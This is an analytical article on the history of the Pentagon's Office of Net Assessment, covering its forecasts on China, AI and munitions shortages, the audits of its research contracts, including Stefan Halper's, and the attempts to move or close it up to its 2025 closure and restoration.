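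The Nation's picture of China was accurate for 1999. China had halved its ground troops since the 1970s, most of its soldiers carried weapons a quarter of a century old, and its air force had no long-range bombers. But it was a much worse guide to the next twenty-five years than the office's picture. China now has the world's second largest military budget and more warships than the United States. The mid-1990s study was still badly wrong about "soon". In 1996 President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during a crisis, and China could do little about it. A Secretary who believed the study might have spent heavily against a threat that was still decades away.

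The Office of Net Assessment was slow to turn its warning about China into a plan, and the rest of the Pentagon took even longer. The office sponsored planning exercises which showed that the American military had no concept for defending its Asian allies against China. In 2010 the Air Force and Navy set up an office for Air-Sea Battle, a concept that would open with strikes on China's radars. Krepinevich dates the first warning about Beijing to about 23 years earlier. He writes in Foreign Affairs that rivalry between the services later obstructed Air-Sea Battle.

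Rivalry is a plausible explanation, since a plan built around bombers, submarines and ships offered the Army very little. But officials also had a respectable reason to resist the plan, because it involved bombing a nuclear-armed country's mainland in the first days of a war, when its leaders might not know what the bombers were targeting.

The office later supported another concept, Archipelagic Defense, under which American and allied forces would hold the chain of islands from Japan through Taiwan and the Philippines to Indonesia. Krepinevich says this has significantly influenced Japan's defence planning and that many of its elements now appear in American plans. He may be right, but he promoted the concept himself, so he is a poor judge of its influence.

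### The 2016 study of a long war

A war may last for years if neither side can win it with an opening attack. In 2016 the office studied what would happen if a war with China or Russia dragged on. Ashton Carter, then Defense Secretary, was surprised that the office wanted to spend its time on this, because the Obama administration was avoiding calling either country a strategic competitor, but he let the study go ahead.

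According to Krepinevich, one finding was that the United States needed large stockpiles of munitions. Another was that NATO needed stronger defences in eastern Europe, to deter a Russian attack and to hold out against one. A third was that American industry could not quickly increase munitions production and was short of skilled workers and strategic materials, such as the rare-earth metals used in the magnets and electronics of many weapons.

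Six years later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Western governments found that Ukraine was firing shells much faster than their factories could make them. In 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earths. This looks like the most useful of the office's publicly known forecasts, because it identified particular shortages early enough for the Pentagon to act, and the remedies were fairly cheap.

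By Krepinevich's account, officials did not heed the warning on rare earths. It was also not new, because newspapers had reported in 2010 that China was holding back shipments to Japan during a dispute. A study that repeats what newspapers have already reported can still be valuable if it leads the Secretary to build a stockpile, but this one apparently didn't.

### Robotics, biology and AI

The 1988 commission mentioned AI as a cost, noting in its report that the price of smart weapons would depend heavily on "their sensor, computer, and artificial intelligence components". In 1992 Krepinevich reported a Soviet forecast that robotics would arrive in a second stage of the revolution, along with lasers and particle beams.

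In his 2002 foreword, Marshall expected the next wave of change to come from "the biological and human sciences" and did not mention AI. The office was still interested in biology more than two decades later. HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, a summary of the office's budget line for studying technology, includes plans for 2025 and 2026 to assess "potential revolutionary advances in biosciences" that could affect future warfare. No war has yet depended on biology the way recent ones have depended on drones, but Marshall gave no date, so his forecast could still prove right.

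The same summary mentions new work on "information-related areas" but doesn't name AI. The budget line received only about $23.5 million in total from 2016 to 2024, and nothing in 2017.

The office studied AI under Baker, Marshall's successor. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, credits the office with supporting the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort in the mid-2010s to keep America's military lead partly through robots and autonomous systems. Defense One's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* (2026) confirms that the office produced a study of AI in 2016, which found a "Cambrian explosion" in robotics and AI, a reference to the period when most of the main groups of animals appeared. The study concluded that these technologies would make war faster and cheaper and would reduce the advantage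 of expensive equipment such as $90 million jets. For the price of one such jet, a country could buy 9,000 drones at $10,000 each, and an enemy would need a way to stop them that cost less than the drones.

Defense One says this is happening in Ukraine, where cheap drones have destroyed costly Russian ships and air defences. The forecast deserves credit, although it concerns robots and prices more than machine intelligence. Defense One gives the study's conclusions but not its research questions, which would better show how far ahead the office was looking.

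### Artificial general intelligence

There is no public evidence that the office ever studied AGI. The nearest link is a 2017 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, which, according to Defense One, was based on the office's 2016 study. Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan, who wrote the report, called it speculative but plausible that general AI, especially superintelligence, could threaten humanity's existence. But the Washington Times (2017) reported that they wrote it for the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. The warning may have been entirely their own.

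The Pentagon treated AGI as a legitimate subject of study at the time. In January 2017 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the government, completed a study for the department with "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title, the Federation of American Scientists reported. If the office said nothing about AGI, it left to others a subject it could have taken up.

In 2026 Baker joined Anthropic, a company that builds advanced AI, to work on the "civilizational implications" of powerful AI systems (Council on Foreign Relations, *Jim Baker*). He told Defense One that "we aren't spending enough time" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves far faster than their makers expect. He thought the greatest risk was to the long-term survival of present institutions, in war and in peace, and said this was one of the questions he had joined Anthropic to work on. His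 remarks may mean that the office had made little progress on the question during his ten years as director, or only that he could not discuss its work.

### Why the record is hard to score

Most of the office's work is secret, and its admirers chose most of the successes that have been publicised. Suppose it made 400 forecasts in fifty years. Its admirers would have 40 successes to write about if one in ten forecasts was right, and 360 if nine in ten were, but their articles would look much the same because nobody prints more than half a dozen. Readers can't judge the office's accuracy without also counting its failures, and there is no public list of its predictions from which to count them.

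Some of the office's famous successes have no supporting document. One admiring magazine profile credited Marshall with seeing the danger of AIDS in the early 1980s, before almost anyone else. According to a newspaper profile, he noticed in 1977 that environmental and demographic crises were undermining the Soviet system, but The Nation found associates who could not recall him ever saying so. Baker's biography at the Hoover Institution states that his assessments of AI, space and cyber warfare "directly shaped" strategy and investment, but it does not name a decision they changed.

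The critics' evidence is patchy too. Senator Chuck Grassley called the office "wasteful and ineffective", and the New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser noted that its work sometimes produced no tangible or immediate results. The office took on risky research, so some of this is to be expected. If every study had succeeded, its questions would have been too easy. Failures also have to be judged against the total number of studies, since a dozen would be a bad record out of fifteen but a very good one out of several hundred.

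Marshall once sponsored a check on the Cold War assessments that he and others had relied on. After the Soviet collapse, researchers interviewed former Soviet officials about what they had been planning. According to the National Security Archive's summary, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, American analysts had exaggerated how aggressive Soviet intentions were because they underestimated the power of the defence industry, which did more than the high command to drive the growth in weapons. Marshall, who had been telling colleagues since the 1960s to study Soviet bureaucracies, was not entirely persuaded.

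The office's own forecasts could still be checked in a similar way. A few people with security clearances could draw fifty of its older studies at random, record what each one predicted and by when, and count how many predictions came true. They could also compare these with the intelligence agencies' predictions from the same years, since even a cheap office should be able to show that it foresaw something the agencies missed.

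## What did outside researchers contribute, and why were their contracts attacked?

Outside researchers produced about four in five of the Office of Net Assessment's studies between March 2016 and November 2020. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2022), counted 303 products by researchers under contract and 71 by the office's own analysts. The contractors were think tanks, universities, small firms and individual professors. From 2019, the office's main critic in Congress focused on these contracts.

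### How the office bought a study

In August 2018 the office published a call for research proposals that would stay open for almost five years. It listed 12 topics, among them future naval warfare, the spread of nuclear weapons, the economics of war, military history and biotechnology. One topic was machine intelligence, including "the design of intelligent agents", a phrase broad enough to cover AGI. The last topic was anything else that might interest the government.

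Proposals arrived in batches, five times a year. Two of the office's analysts graded each proposal independently, and a third joined them if the price was over $1 million. They gave one grade for the study's likely value to the office and another for the bidder's ability and record. The research director then decided which proposals to fund, and Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon's administrative arm, signed the contracts.

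In ordinary government contracting, officials specify what they want and firms compete to supply it. For this research, the bidder's own proposal became the contract. This suits research because officials cannot request a study that none of them has thought of. But nobody else is bidding to write the same study, so little holds the price down, and if the proposal is vague, the contract will be too.

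The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment's Contract Administration Procedures* (2022) lists 88 contracts of this kind between October 2015 and December 2020, worth $27.1 million in total, or about $308,000 each on average. The total excludes studies by federally funded research centres, such as those RAND runs, because the Office of Net Assessment did not administer those contracts.

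The office seldom drew important conclusions from a single outside study. Its director, James Baker, and his chief of staff told the inspectors that such conclusions rested on dozens of studies of a topic. The staff used these studies to write two-page memos to the Secretary, which might take less than a week, and full net assessments, which could take six to eight years. In 2020 the office reported issuing two net assessments and more than 150 reports of all kinds.

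Baker decided who saw each study. Almost all went out on paper, with instructions that restricted or prohibited sharing them. The inspectors interviewed five senior officials who regularly received the studies, and all five thought the office a useful "honest broker" outside the Pentagon bureaucracy. They also wanted a way to find out what other studies it had. One had been about to pay for a study of Chinese strategic plans when he learned that the office had already done the work. Baker refused to build a search tool and said he kept senior leaders informed through calls, emails and meetings. That worked for people he met often, but an official he rarely spoke to could easily pay for a study the office had already done.

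### The Dupuy Institute's contracts

The Dupuy Institute, a small research organisation in Virginia, uses historical data on past wars to study how forces fight and how many people they lose. *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment*, by its director, Christopher Lawrence, lists three reports the institute wrote for Andrew Marshall. The first, in 2003, traced Soviet and Russian influence on Chinese military doctrine. In the second, in 2004, the institute tried to measure the value of situational awareness, which means knowing where one's own and the enemy's forces are. The third, in 2008, examined how well classical theories of counterinsurgency apply to real operations.

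Marshall also paid for most of an estimate of casualties in Iraq in 2004. He put in $75,000 after a phone call from the Center for Army Analysis, which added $20,000 and ran the project. This was a quick way to get an independent answer to an urgent question, but it also shows how much depended on personal contact with Marshall.

The 2004 report on situational awareness is evidence against the charge that contractors told Marshall what he wanted to hear. The revolution in military affairs, the idea most closely associated with him, assumed that better information would give an army a huge advantage. Lawrence writes that the report "did not provide overwhelming support" for it, but Marshall hired the institute again. But this is only one case, and it comes from a contractor who benefited from Marshall's patronage. After Marshall retired, the institute bid for a large contract under his successor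 and lost.

Lawrence thinks the office spent $12 million or $13 million a year on contracts, out of roughly $20 million, partly because he once saw a large contract by accident. The contracts on the auditors' list total less than $7 million a year on average. The federally funded centres may account for some of the difference.

### A school or a closed circle?

People who had worked for Marshall jokingly called themselves graduates of "St. Andrew's Prep", and several later held senior positions. James Roche, one of his assistants in the 1970s, became Secretary of the Air Force in 2001. Dennis Ross, his deputy in the early 1980s, later led American efforts to negotiate peace between Israel and its neighbours. Barry Watts ran the Pentagon's programme analysis office under Donald Rumsfeld. Andrew Krepinevich led the think tank CSBA for about two decades, and his successor, Thomas Mahnken, had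 also worked in Marshall's office.

The people it trained were probably the office's most lasting product, because net assessment is learned mainly by apprenticeship and for decades Marshall's office and its contractors were almost the only place to learn it. The contracts also let the office hire a historian or an economist for one study without creating a permanent job. A professor with no military career to protect could write that a new aircraft was a poor investment, when a colonel hoping for promotion might not have done so.

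The same network could make one opinion look like several. CSBA employed former staff of the office and regularly received funding from it. For example, the office promoted Air-Sea Battle, and CSBA published the best-known paper on it. A Secretary who heard the idea from both could easily have thought they had reached it independently.

Newcomers were at a disadvantage too, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General, because bidders who had never worked for the office got a low grade for their record. The inspectors blamed the way the office weighted that grade against the grade for the merit of the idea. That explanation is odd, because the office gave more weight to merit, which should have helped newcomers.

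The office funded only 32 of the 127 proposals that the inspectors examined. But the sample was not random, and the office could not say how many proposals it had received because it did not record every proposal it rejected.

Two of the awards are hard to explain. In 2020 Baron LLC proposed a study called "Anticipating a Major Shift in U.S. Military Strategy". Both analysts graded it marginal on both counts, which should have disqualified it under the office's rules, but it received $360,603. In 2021 the Hudson Institute, the think tank that Herman Kahn founded, proposed "Civilization and Barbarism in Future World Politics". One analyst had read it five times without working out its purpose and wrote, "I would hide it from the majority of the Department". The other found it acceptable, and the office paid $648,728.

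Baker and his chief of staff did not recognise the two proposals and were unsure why the office had funded them. Baker said he could overrule his analysts when he knew more about a subject, and that 125 of the 127 decisions had followed the rules. A director should sometimes overrule analysts, because an idea that two careful readers find strange may be what such an office exists to explore. But he should write down his reasons, and in these cases nobody could reconstruct them.

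### Stefan Halper's four studies

Stefan Halper, an American professor who taught at Cambridge, was an FBI informant. In 2016 he secretly recorded members of Donald Trump's presidential campaign for the FBI's inquiry into the campaign's links with Russia. His role and his Pentagon contracts became public in 2018. In January 2019 Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Senate finance committee, asked the inspector general to review allegations that the office had used the contracts for partisan, improper or wasteful purposes.

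The DoD Office of Inspector General replied with *DoD OIG Review of ONA Contracts with Professor Stefan Halper* (2019), which covers four contracts worth a little over $1 million.

| Awarded | Price | Subject | Footnotes citing Halper's interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | $197,626 | China's psychological, media and legal warfare | 11 of 461 |
| July 2014 | $204,000 | China in 2030 | 1 of 595 |
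| September 2015 | $244,960 | Russian and Chinese cooperation against the United States | 0 of 851 |
| September 2016 | $411,575 | Effects of China's slowing economy on India and its neighbours | 0 of 348 |

Marshall retired eight months before the third contract was awarded, so the inspectors cannot be quite right in writing that he approved the first three contracts and Baker the fourth.

Halper delivered every report, though one batch of eight papers arrived about three weeks late. He supplied more papers than promised under two of the contracts and charged $6,000 less than the agreed price for the last. The office's analysts had rated all four proposals acceptable or outstanding, although Grassley reported in a press release, reprinted by River Cities' Reader (2020), that reviews of the proposals had also drawn criticism.

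The office could not show that Halper had done the research the way he had promised. His proposals named people he would interview, including a former Russian deputy foreign minister and a former US Navy Secretary. Only 12 of his 2,255 footnotes cite an interview he conducted, and the office had no other evidence that he spoke to the people on his lists. For the 2015 study, he also proposed trips to Beijing, Moscow and London costing $9,260, but billed $14,718 for three trips to London and one to New York. The total stayed within the contract because he spent less than planned on papers by other academics.

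The interviews may have happened despite the missing footnotes, since former officials often talk on condition that nobody cites them. In a letter to the office, Grassley (2020) repeated press reports that many of the people Halper had named as sources denied contributing. If the denials were true, Halper had misled the office about his research, which would be more serious than leaving out footnotes. The inspectors could not settle the question because the office had never asked him for proof.

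Staff told the inspectors that they treated other contractors the same way, judging each study by its content without comparing it with the contract. That is a reasonable way to buy an essay on military history, which readers can check in a library, but a poor way to buy a study that depends on what Russian or Chinese insiders said in private.

The review reports no political use of the money but does not rule it out, because Grassley's four questions to the inspectors concerned approval, delivery, price and legality. The contracts' dates and subjects still make political use unlikely. The office awarded three of the four before the FBI opened its inquiry in July 2016, and all four paid for studies of Asia or Russia, which Halper delivered. The largest award came two months after the inquiry began, which is a reason to ask about it, but nothing in the review connects the two.

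Grassley's criticism of the office's records was better supported. Grassley (2019) told the acting Defense Secretary, Mark Esper, that the office's controls over contractors were "weak or non-existent", and asked for everything on Halper's contracts. According to Grassley (2020), the office first sent a single page with none of the documents, and then an incomplete set two weeks later. Baker maintained that Halper's work was of "high quality" and met the terms of his contracts. The quality of the work is a matter of judgement, but the office could not have known whether it met the terms, because it had not checked.

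### Adam Lovinger's complaint

Adam Lovinger, an analyst in the office, had complained about its contracts before Grassley took up the subject. In *Letter to Sean O'Donnell, Acting Inspector General of the Department of Defense*, Grassley (2020) called Lovinger's case "the genesis" of the allegations.

Much of what is public about the complaint comes from Lovinger's lawyer, Sean Bigley, through The Washington Times (2018), a conservative newspaper. Bigley said nobody in the office seemed to know what Halper was doing for his money. He said Halper passed much of the work to other academics, kept the rest of the money as a middleman and earned "astronomically more than others similarly situated".

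The contracts partly support him. The 2015 agreement openly provided for eight papers by other people, for which Halper budgeted $24,000, about a tenth of the price. But he also had to write the main analysis himself. His four contracts averaged about $265,000, somewhat less than the office's usual award in the following years. The office's average includes think tanks with staff to pay, so Halper may still have earned more than other individual professors.

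The office accused Lovinger of mishandling sensitive material, and he lost his security clearance. The Washington Times (2019) reported that a Defense Department administrative judge found after a closed hearing that he had mishandled secrets, and that an appeal board agreed. Bigley called the case a sham and said that Navy investigators had found no leak. Lovinger complained to the inspector general that Baker had retaliated against him. The complaint was still open in September 2019. The Pentagon was then moving to dismiss him, according to The Washington Times (2019).

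The inspectors' review of Halper's contracts shows that Lovinger was right to worry about how the office managed them, but not that the office punished him for complaining. The judge ruled on a separate question, which was how Lovinger had handled secrets. Because the hearing was closed, outsiders cannot tell whether the office would have pursued a colleague who had handled secrets the same way but had not complained.

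### The $9.8 million

In January 2022 the inspector general published a wider audit of 23 contracts worth $13.5 million. The auditors found faults in all 23, including $9.8 million of bills that officials had "inappropriately" approved. Most of those bills were included because letters of appointment were late, so the total is not strong evidence of large-scale waste.

Each contract needs a named official to check the work and approve the bills. Washington Headquarters Services was supposed to appoint that person in writing within 14 days, but took 278 days on average. In the meantime, trained staff in the Office of Net Assessment approved the bills without authority. Even after an official was appointed, she sometimes handed the task to colleagues, which the rules forbid. These two practices account for $9.1 million. One classified contract makes up almost $6 million of the overall total,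 and its contracting officer lacked the security clearance to read what the contractor was supposed to do.

The remaining $0.7 million in bills is more troubling. The office approved some of these bills without supporting documents, and the auditors could not identify who at Washington Headquarters Services approved the others. Such payments could be fraudulent, but the auditors did not report any fraud.

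They also warned that the office could not verify whether it had received $4.1 million of services under two support contracts, one for security and one for running events. This warning did not concern the quality of research.

Baker replied that the research programme would have stopped if his staff had waited for the letters. Both organisations accepted all the recommendations. The office had already improved its files after the Halper review. Five of the 12 older contracts lacked documents to support the contractor's bills, compared with none of the 11 newer ones, although the newer files were still missing some correspondence.

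Two weeks later, in the Senate speech *Office of Net Assessment*, Grassley (2022) called the office a "slush fund for irrelevant and political research projects". He quoted Baker's assurance in February 2020 that the office compared all finished work with the contract, and called it "absolutely false". The office's staff had admitted in 2019 that they had not done this for Halper's studies. But the assurance was probably closer to the truth by the time Baker wrote it, because the auditors found that the office had begun to document such checks.

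In a separate evaluation that March, the inspector general found that the office's own analysts had no written procedures for producing studies, and that nobody checked whether they had notes or documents to support their sources. Baker rejected the advice to write such procedures, arguing that elaborate regulations do not produce good intellectual work. He also complained that his office had faced more than ten other inquiries in four years. He was right that no manual can teach analysts to have ideas, but checking their interview notes would not have stopped them from doing so.

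### Had the office stopped doing net assessments?

Grassley's most damaging charge was that the office no longer did net assessments. In a July 2020 speech, *Office of Net Assessment*, Grassley (2020) cited Baker's testimony that it had produced no annual net assessment since 2007. He added that the department had rewritten the office's charter that April to excuse this, removing the word "shall" from the duty to produce them. He proposed halving the office's budget to $10 million a year and requiring an annual assessment.

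The DoD Office of Inspector General disagreed. The assessment office had listed more than 500 products since 2007, and the inspectors read 29 of them, four of which were labelled net assessments. The assessment office did not produce a net assessment every year because each one took several years. Its new charter still listed independent net assessments first among the director's duties.

Baker's testimony and the inspectors' findings are compatible, because an office can produce net assessments without producing one a year. But Lawrence, who admired Marshall, noticed a change, as Grassley did. He recalls an annual assessment of the Soviet Union and its allies that apparently ended in 1991. He writes that the office then did "lots of analysis but no net assessments", and that this became an issue. As an outsider, he could not have seen the classified assessments. Still, many think tanks already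 do work like Halper's study of how a slower Chinese economy would affect India and its neighbours, and it is hard to see why that study needed an office with special access to American military secrets.

Grassley later proposed that Congress's auditors calculate how much the office spent on net assessment itself. This would have been more useful than an annual report, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. Grassley also accused the office of classifying its list of contracts to escape scrutiny, according to Capitol Releases, which republishes congressional press statements. The inspectors had found that the office marked a list of unclassified titles secret and closed to foreigners, and that the restriction on foreigners broke the rules, but they did not say the office was trying to hide anything.

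In a statement that Capitol Releases also carries, Grassley called the Pentagon's move against the office a "wise move" that would save over $20 million a year. That was roughly the office's whole budget, including the money for the studies that the five senior officials had told the inspectors they valued.

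## How did the office survive attempts to move or close it before 2025?

Two Defense Secretaries, William Cohen in 1997 and Chuck Hagel in 2013, considered moving the Office of Net Assessment out of the Pentagon or closing it. Both dropped the idea after former officials objected. Hagel ended the director's direct access to the Secretary, but Congress restored it a year later.

### From the White House to the Pentagon

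The office's work began outside the Pentagon. Marshall left RAND for the White House in 1969 as an aide to Henry Kissinger, then National Security Adviser, and later ran a small net assessment group on the National Security Council staff. In 1973 James Schlesinger, who had worked with Marshall at RAND, became Defense Secretary and brought him to the Pentagon. The obituary *Andrew Marshall, Pentagon's gnomic Yoda of long-range planning, dies at 97* credits Schlesinger with creating the office, while Krepinevich, in Foreign Affairs, describes a deal between Schlesinger and Kissinger. The office opened in November 1973 despite Admiral Moorer's objections.

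The move brought Marshall closer to the American forces that were one side of every comparison his office made. It also made the office dependent on one cabinet member, who could close it without asking the rest of the government.

Little public evidence suggests that the office's position changed over the next two decades. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senior HASC Official Pushes Back on Office of Net Assessment Moves* reported that Marshall had answered directly to the Secretary since 1973. The Office of the Secretary of War's list of key officials doesn't mention a break in this arrangement either, but its entry on the post is so short that it would probably omit a temporary interruption.

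### William Cohen's plan

Cohen took office in January 1997. According to Krepinevich, he soon considered moving the office from the Pentagon to the National War College, a school for senior officers across the Potomac River. Former officials and strategists argued against the plan, and the office stayed where it was.

Krepinevich doesn't name the defenders or give Cohen's reasons, so this is the least documented of the attempts. Moving the office to a college would probably have done a lot of harm even if it had kept its staff and budget, because the director would have seen less of the Secretary and the armed services would have found it easier to ignore his requests for information.

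### Chuck Hagel's review

Hagel became Secretary in February 2013, just before automatic spending cuts known as sequestration took effect. At a press briefing that December, he said the cuts would take about $500 billion from defence over ten years, on top of $487 billion the department was already cutting (Department of Defense, 2013). He had ordered major headquarters to reduce their budgets by 20%, starting with his own.

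By October, Pentagon leaders were asking whether Marshall and his office had "outlived their usefulness", according to The Washington Post's *Pentagon weighs future of its inscrutable nonagenarian futurist, Andrew W. Marshall* (2013). It is unclear who first wanted to close the office. Roll Call's *Pentagon Think Tank Moved in Org Chart Shuffle* (2013) quotes a report that blamed "some inside the Pentagon", but Krepinevich writes that Hagel himself explored closing it.

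The Post put the office's cost at about $10 million a year. Closing it would have saved about $100 million over ten years, or 0.02% of the $500 billion. But Hagel wanted to save at least $1 billion over five years from his own headquarters, and closing the office would have saved $50 million in that time, or 5% of his target. Officials looking for headquarters savings therefore had a reason to consider closing it.

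Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Hagel on 10 October that abolishing the office would be "a serious error", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Keep Net Assessment Office Open* reported. Randy Forbes, a Virginia Republican who chaired the panel on naval forces, led the group. All four came from Virginia, Connecticut or Hawaii, which have large naval bases or shipyards, so they may have had local reasons to support an office that kept warning about China's navy. Think tanks also objected. Brookings' *Bad Idea for the Pentagon's Idea Shop* imagined a rival general's wish list of American mistakes, with closing the office as the last item.

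The most impressive support came from six former Defense Secretaries of both parties, who wrote to "strongly urge" Hagel to keep "this small but unique office and its function". They said it had "repeatedly paid enormous dividends" in difficult times. Nine living people had run the Pentagon between the office's creation and Hagel's arrival, so two-thirds of them signed. Krepinevich quotes the letter but doesn't name the six, so it is unclear whether Cohen was one of them.

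### What Hagel changed

Hagel announced on 4 December 2013 that he would keep the office but put it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, James Miller. He said this would help its analysis influence strategy, and that he also wanted fewer people reporting directly to him. He promised that the office would keep "direct links" to the Secretary. But the Department of Defense's fact sheet, *Office of the Secretary of Defense Organizational Review*, states that the office would report to the Secretary "through the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy". Miller said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reforms Are About 'Leading by Example,' Official Says* (2013) that it would "retain an independent voice".

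Hagel's argument had some merit, because the policy staff draft the department's strategy and a study they never see is unlikely to affect it. But Hagel could have fixed this by telling Marshall to send them more of his work. Making Marshall their subordinate gave them power over studies that might show their strategy was wrong.

What happened to the budget is less clear. The Heritage Foundation opinion article *Obama defunding the Pentagon's net assessment brains* cited reports that Hagel would "cripple its funding", but neither his briefing nor the fact sheet mentioned a cut to the office's money. Hagel did tell all his principal staff assistants, including Marshall, to plan for the 20% reduction by 2019. If the office had been cut by the full 20%, it would have lost about $2 million of its $10 million a year.

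### Congress reverses the move

Forbes called the decision "truly foolish" and warned that it would expose the office to political pressure. In January 2014 two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and Tim Kaine, and a Republican, John Cornyn, introduced the U.S. Senate bill *To establish the Office of Net Assessment within the Department of Defense* (2014). The bill would have written the office into permanent law, forbidden the Secretary of Defense to let anyone else supervise its head, and given it a separate line in the defence budget. LegiScan's *US SB1906* (2014) shows that the bill died in committee.

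The House Armed Services Committee took up the idea in May, in its draft of the annual defence bill, *H.R. 4435—FY15 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2014). The committee agreed with Hagel that the office's work should influence strategy, but it worried that the move would take away the office's freedom to study subjects outside the under secretary's priorities. It also doubted that the move would save much money. It proposed that the office report directly to the Secretary and receive a separate budget line and more money.

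The final version, section 904 of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2015* (2014), restored direct access to the Secretary but left out the separate budget line, which would have made it hard for a Secretary to cut the office's money without Congress noticing. The section's heading names the Office of Net Assessment, but its text requires only "an independent organization" that produces net assessments, so a later Secretary could argue that a different organisation would satisfy the law.

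President Barack Obama signed the law on 19 December 2014. Hagel had ordered his reorganisation to begin at once and finish by 1 January 2015, so the office spent at most about a year under the policy staff.

### From Marshall to Baker

Marshall retired on 5 January 2015, seventeen days after the law took effect. Muradian and McLeary (2014) had reported the previous October that the office might struggle to stay independent without him. Krepinevich, whose think tank still worked for the office, told them that the next director would need an understanding of net assessment, a significant budget and the freedom to choose what to study.

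Andrew May ran the office for four months until Ashton Carter, who had replaced Hagel in February, appointed James Baker. Baker came from the Joint Staff, where he had been strategist to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He would report directly to Carter, as the new law required.

This time the argument was about what the office should study. A congressional source told Defense Daily that Carter had talked about focusing the office more on day-to-day issues. Forbes accused the Pentagon of restricting it to short-term threats, when it had traditionally looked 10, 15 or 20 years ahead. Carter's spokeswoman replied that he wanted the work to stay focused on the future but have "present relevance", and that Baker would help him consider the long-term consequences of near-term decisions. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025) mentions press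 reports from 2015 that Carter wanted both short-term and long-term work.

The office's 2016 studies of a long war and of robotics and AI suggest that Forbes was too pessimistic, since neither was day-to-day work.

Section 904 would have done little to stop Carter if he had wanted only short-term work, because it guarantees the director access to the Secretary but not the right to choose what to study.

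### Is a new Secretary the greatest danger?

Krepinevich argues that opponents of the office have usually come closest to succeeding early in a Secretary's tenure, before the Secretary has learned its value. His examples are Cohen and Hagel. He leaves out Robert Gates, whose 2011 proposal to cut the office's research budget failed, according to the Heritage Foundation.

| Secretary | Took office | Proposal | Time in office | Result |
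|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Cohen | January 1997 | Move the office to the National War College | Under a year | Dropped |
| Robert Gates | December 2006 | Cut research by a little over $1 million a year | Over four years | Dropped |
| Chuck Hagel | February 2013 | Close the office, then put it under the policy staff | Up to nine months | Office kept, and Congress reversed the move |

Both serious threats fit the claim because they came in a Secretary's first year, but two cases are not much evidence. A new Secretary took over twelve times between November 1973 and January 2015, so about 30% of that period fell in some Secretary's first year. If threats came at random, the chance that both serious ones would fall in a first year is about one in eleven. If the threat under Gates is also counted, the chance that at least two of the three would is about one in five.

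Krepinevich's explanation is also open to doubt. New Secretaries reorganise many things, and only one of the eight changes Hagel announced concerned the office. Tight budgets were at least as important in 2013 as Hagel's inexperience. Gates knew the office well and later wrote the foreword to an admiring biography of Marshall, but he looked for savings there when he had to shrink the Pentagon.

Krepinevich may still be right that familiarity helps. Neither Cohen nor Hagel had held a civilian job in the Pentagon before running it, but Carter had used the office's work while working there in the 1990s. He later approved the long-war study despite his doubts.

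### Marshall's protection and the office's

Marshall's long career was the office's best protection. By 2013 he had served every Secretary for forty years, and his former staff worked in think tanks all over Washington. That helps explain how an office of about a dozen people found so many defenders so quickly. But this protection depended largely on Marshall himself, and he was 92, so officials could treat the office's future as a question of when he should retire. Miller defended putting the office under the policy staff by saying that Hagel wanted to make better use of Marshall's expertise, but that reason would not apply to Marshall's successors.

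It is hard to tell how much the former Secretaries valued the office and how much they valued Marshall. The political scientist Michael Desch, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Eight Rules to Guide the Search for the Next Director of Net Assessment*, found that only two of the later Secretaries Marshall served mentioned him in their memoirs. Donald Rumsfeld praised him warmly and Harold Brown mentioned him in passing. Secretaries can't write much about secret studies, so this doesn't prove that the others ignored his work. But signing a letter is easy, so a signature is weaker evidence of an office's influence than a decision that a Secretary changed because of its work.

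Support in Congress was more likely to last. Forbes and his allies defended the principle that somebody should be able to tell the Secretary that the department was heading in the wrong direction, and they kept defending it after Marshall left. But this support depended on a few interested members, who would eventually leave Congress, as Forbes did after losing a primary in 2016.

The office still had its small budget after Marshall left, but this gave it only limited protection. Closing the office to save money seemed pointless, but so small a budget also supported no factories and few jobs that other members of Congress would fight for. A Secretary who wanted to close it for some other reason would have faced little political opposition.

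Section 904 was the only new protection that did not depend on who ran the office. But it set no penalty for a Secretary who disobeyed it and did not require the Secretary to warn Congress before closing the office.

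## What happened to the office in 2025 and 2026?

Pete Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment with a memo on 13 March 2025, less than seven weeks after he became Defense Secretary. By late October he had brought it back with lower standing and a smaller budget.

### The March memo

Hegseth gave orders to three officials, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, which drew on a copy of the memo. The Pentagon's director of administration had to move the office's civilians to other "mission critical positions" and send its military officers back to their services. The top acquisition official had to ensure that contracting staff ended all the office's contracts. The deputy secretary had 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office to suit Hegseth's priorities.

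Ending the contracts probably did the most immediate damage. Outside researchers wrote roughly four in five of the office's studies in the late 2010s, so most of its output would have stopped even if every analyst had stayed. The damage from scattering the analysts may take longer to repair, because apprenticeship is difficult when a dozen colleagues have all moved to different jobs.

The Pentagon was open about its intention to rebuild the office. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said on the day of the closure that the new office would be "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities" (Bertuca, 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*). In a New York Times report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, a spokesman suggested that it would reopen with "a new focus on national security challenges", although the old office had worked on little else. Hegseth may not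 yet have known what he wanted instead, since he could have ordered a new design in the closure memo if he had one.

### The October restoration

The plan was due on 12 April 2025. The office's return became public more than six months later, on 24 October, when The Washington Post published "Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment". The office had been gone for about seven months. The deputy secretary may have finished the plan on time and then taken months to carry it out.

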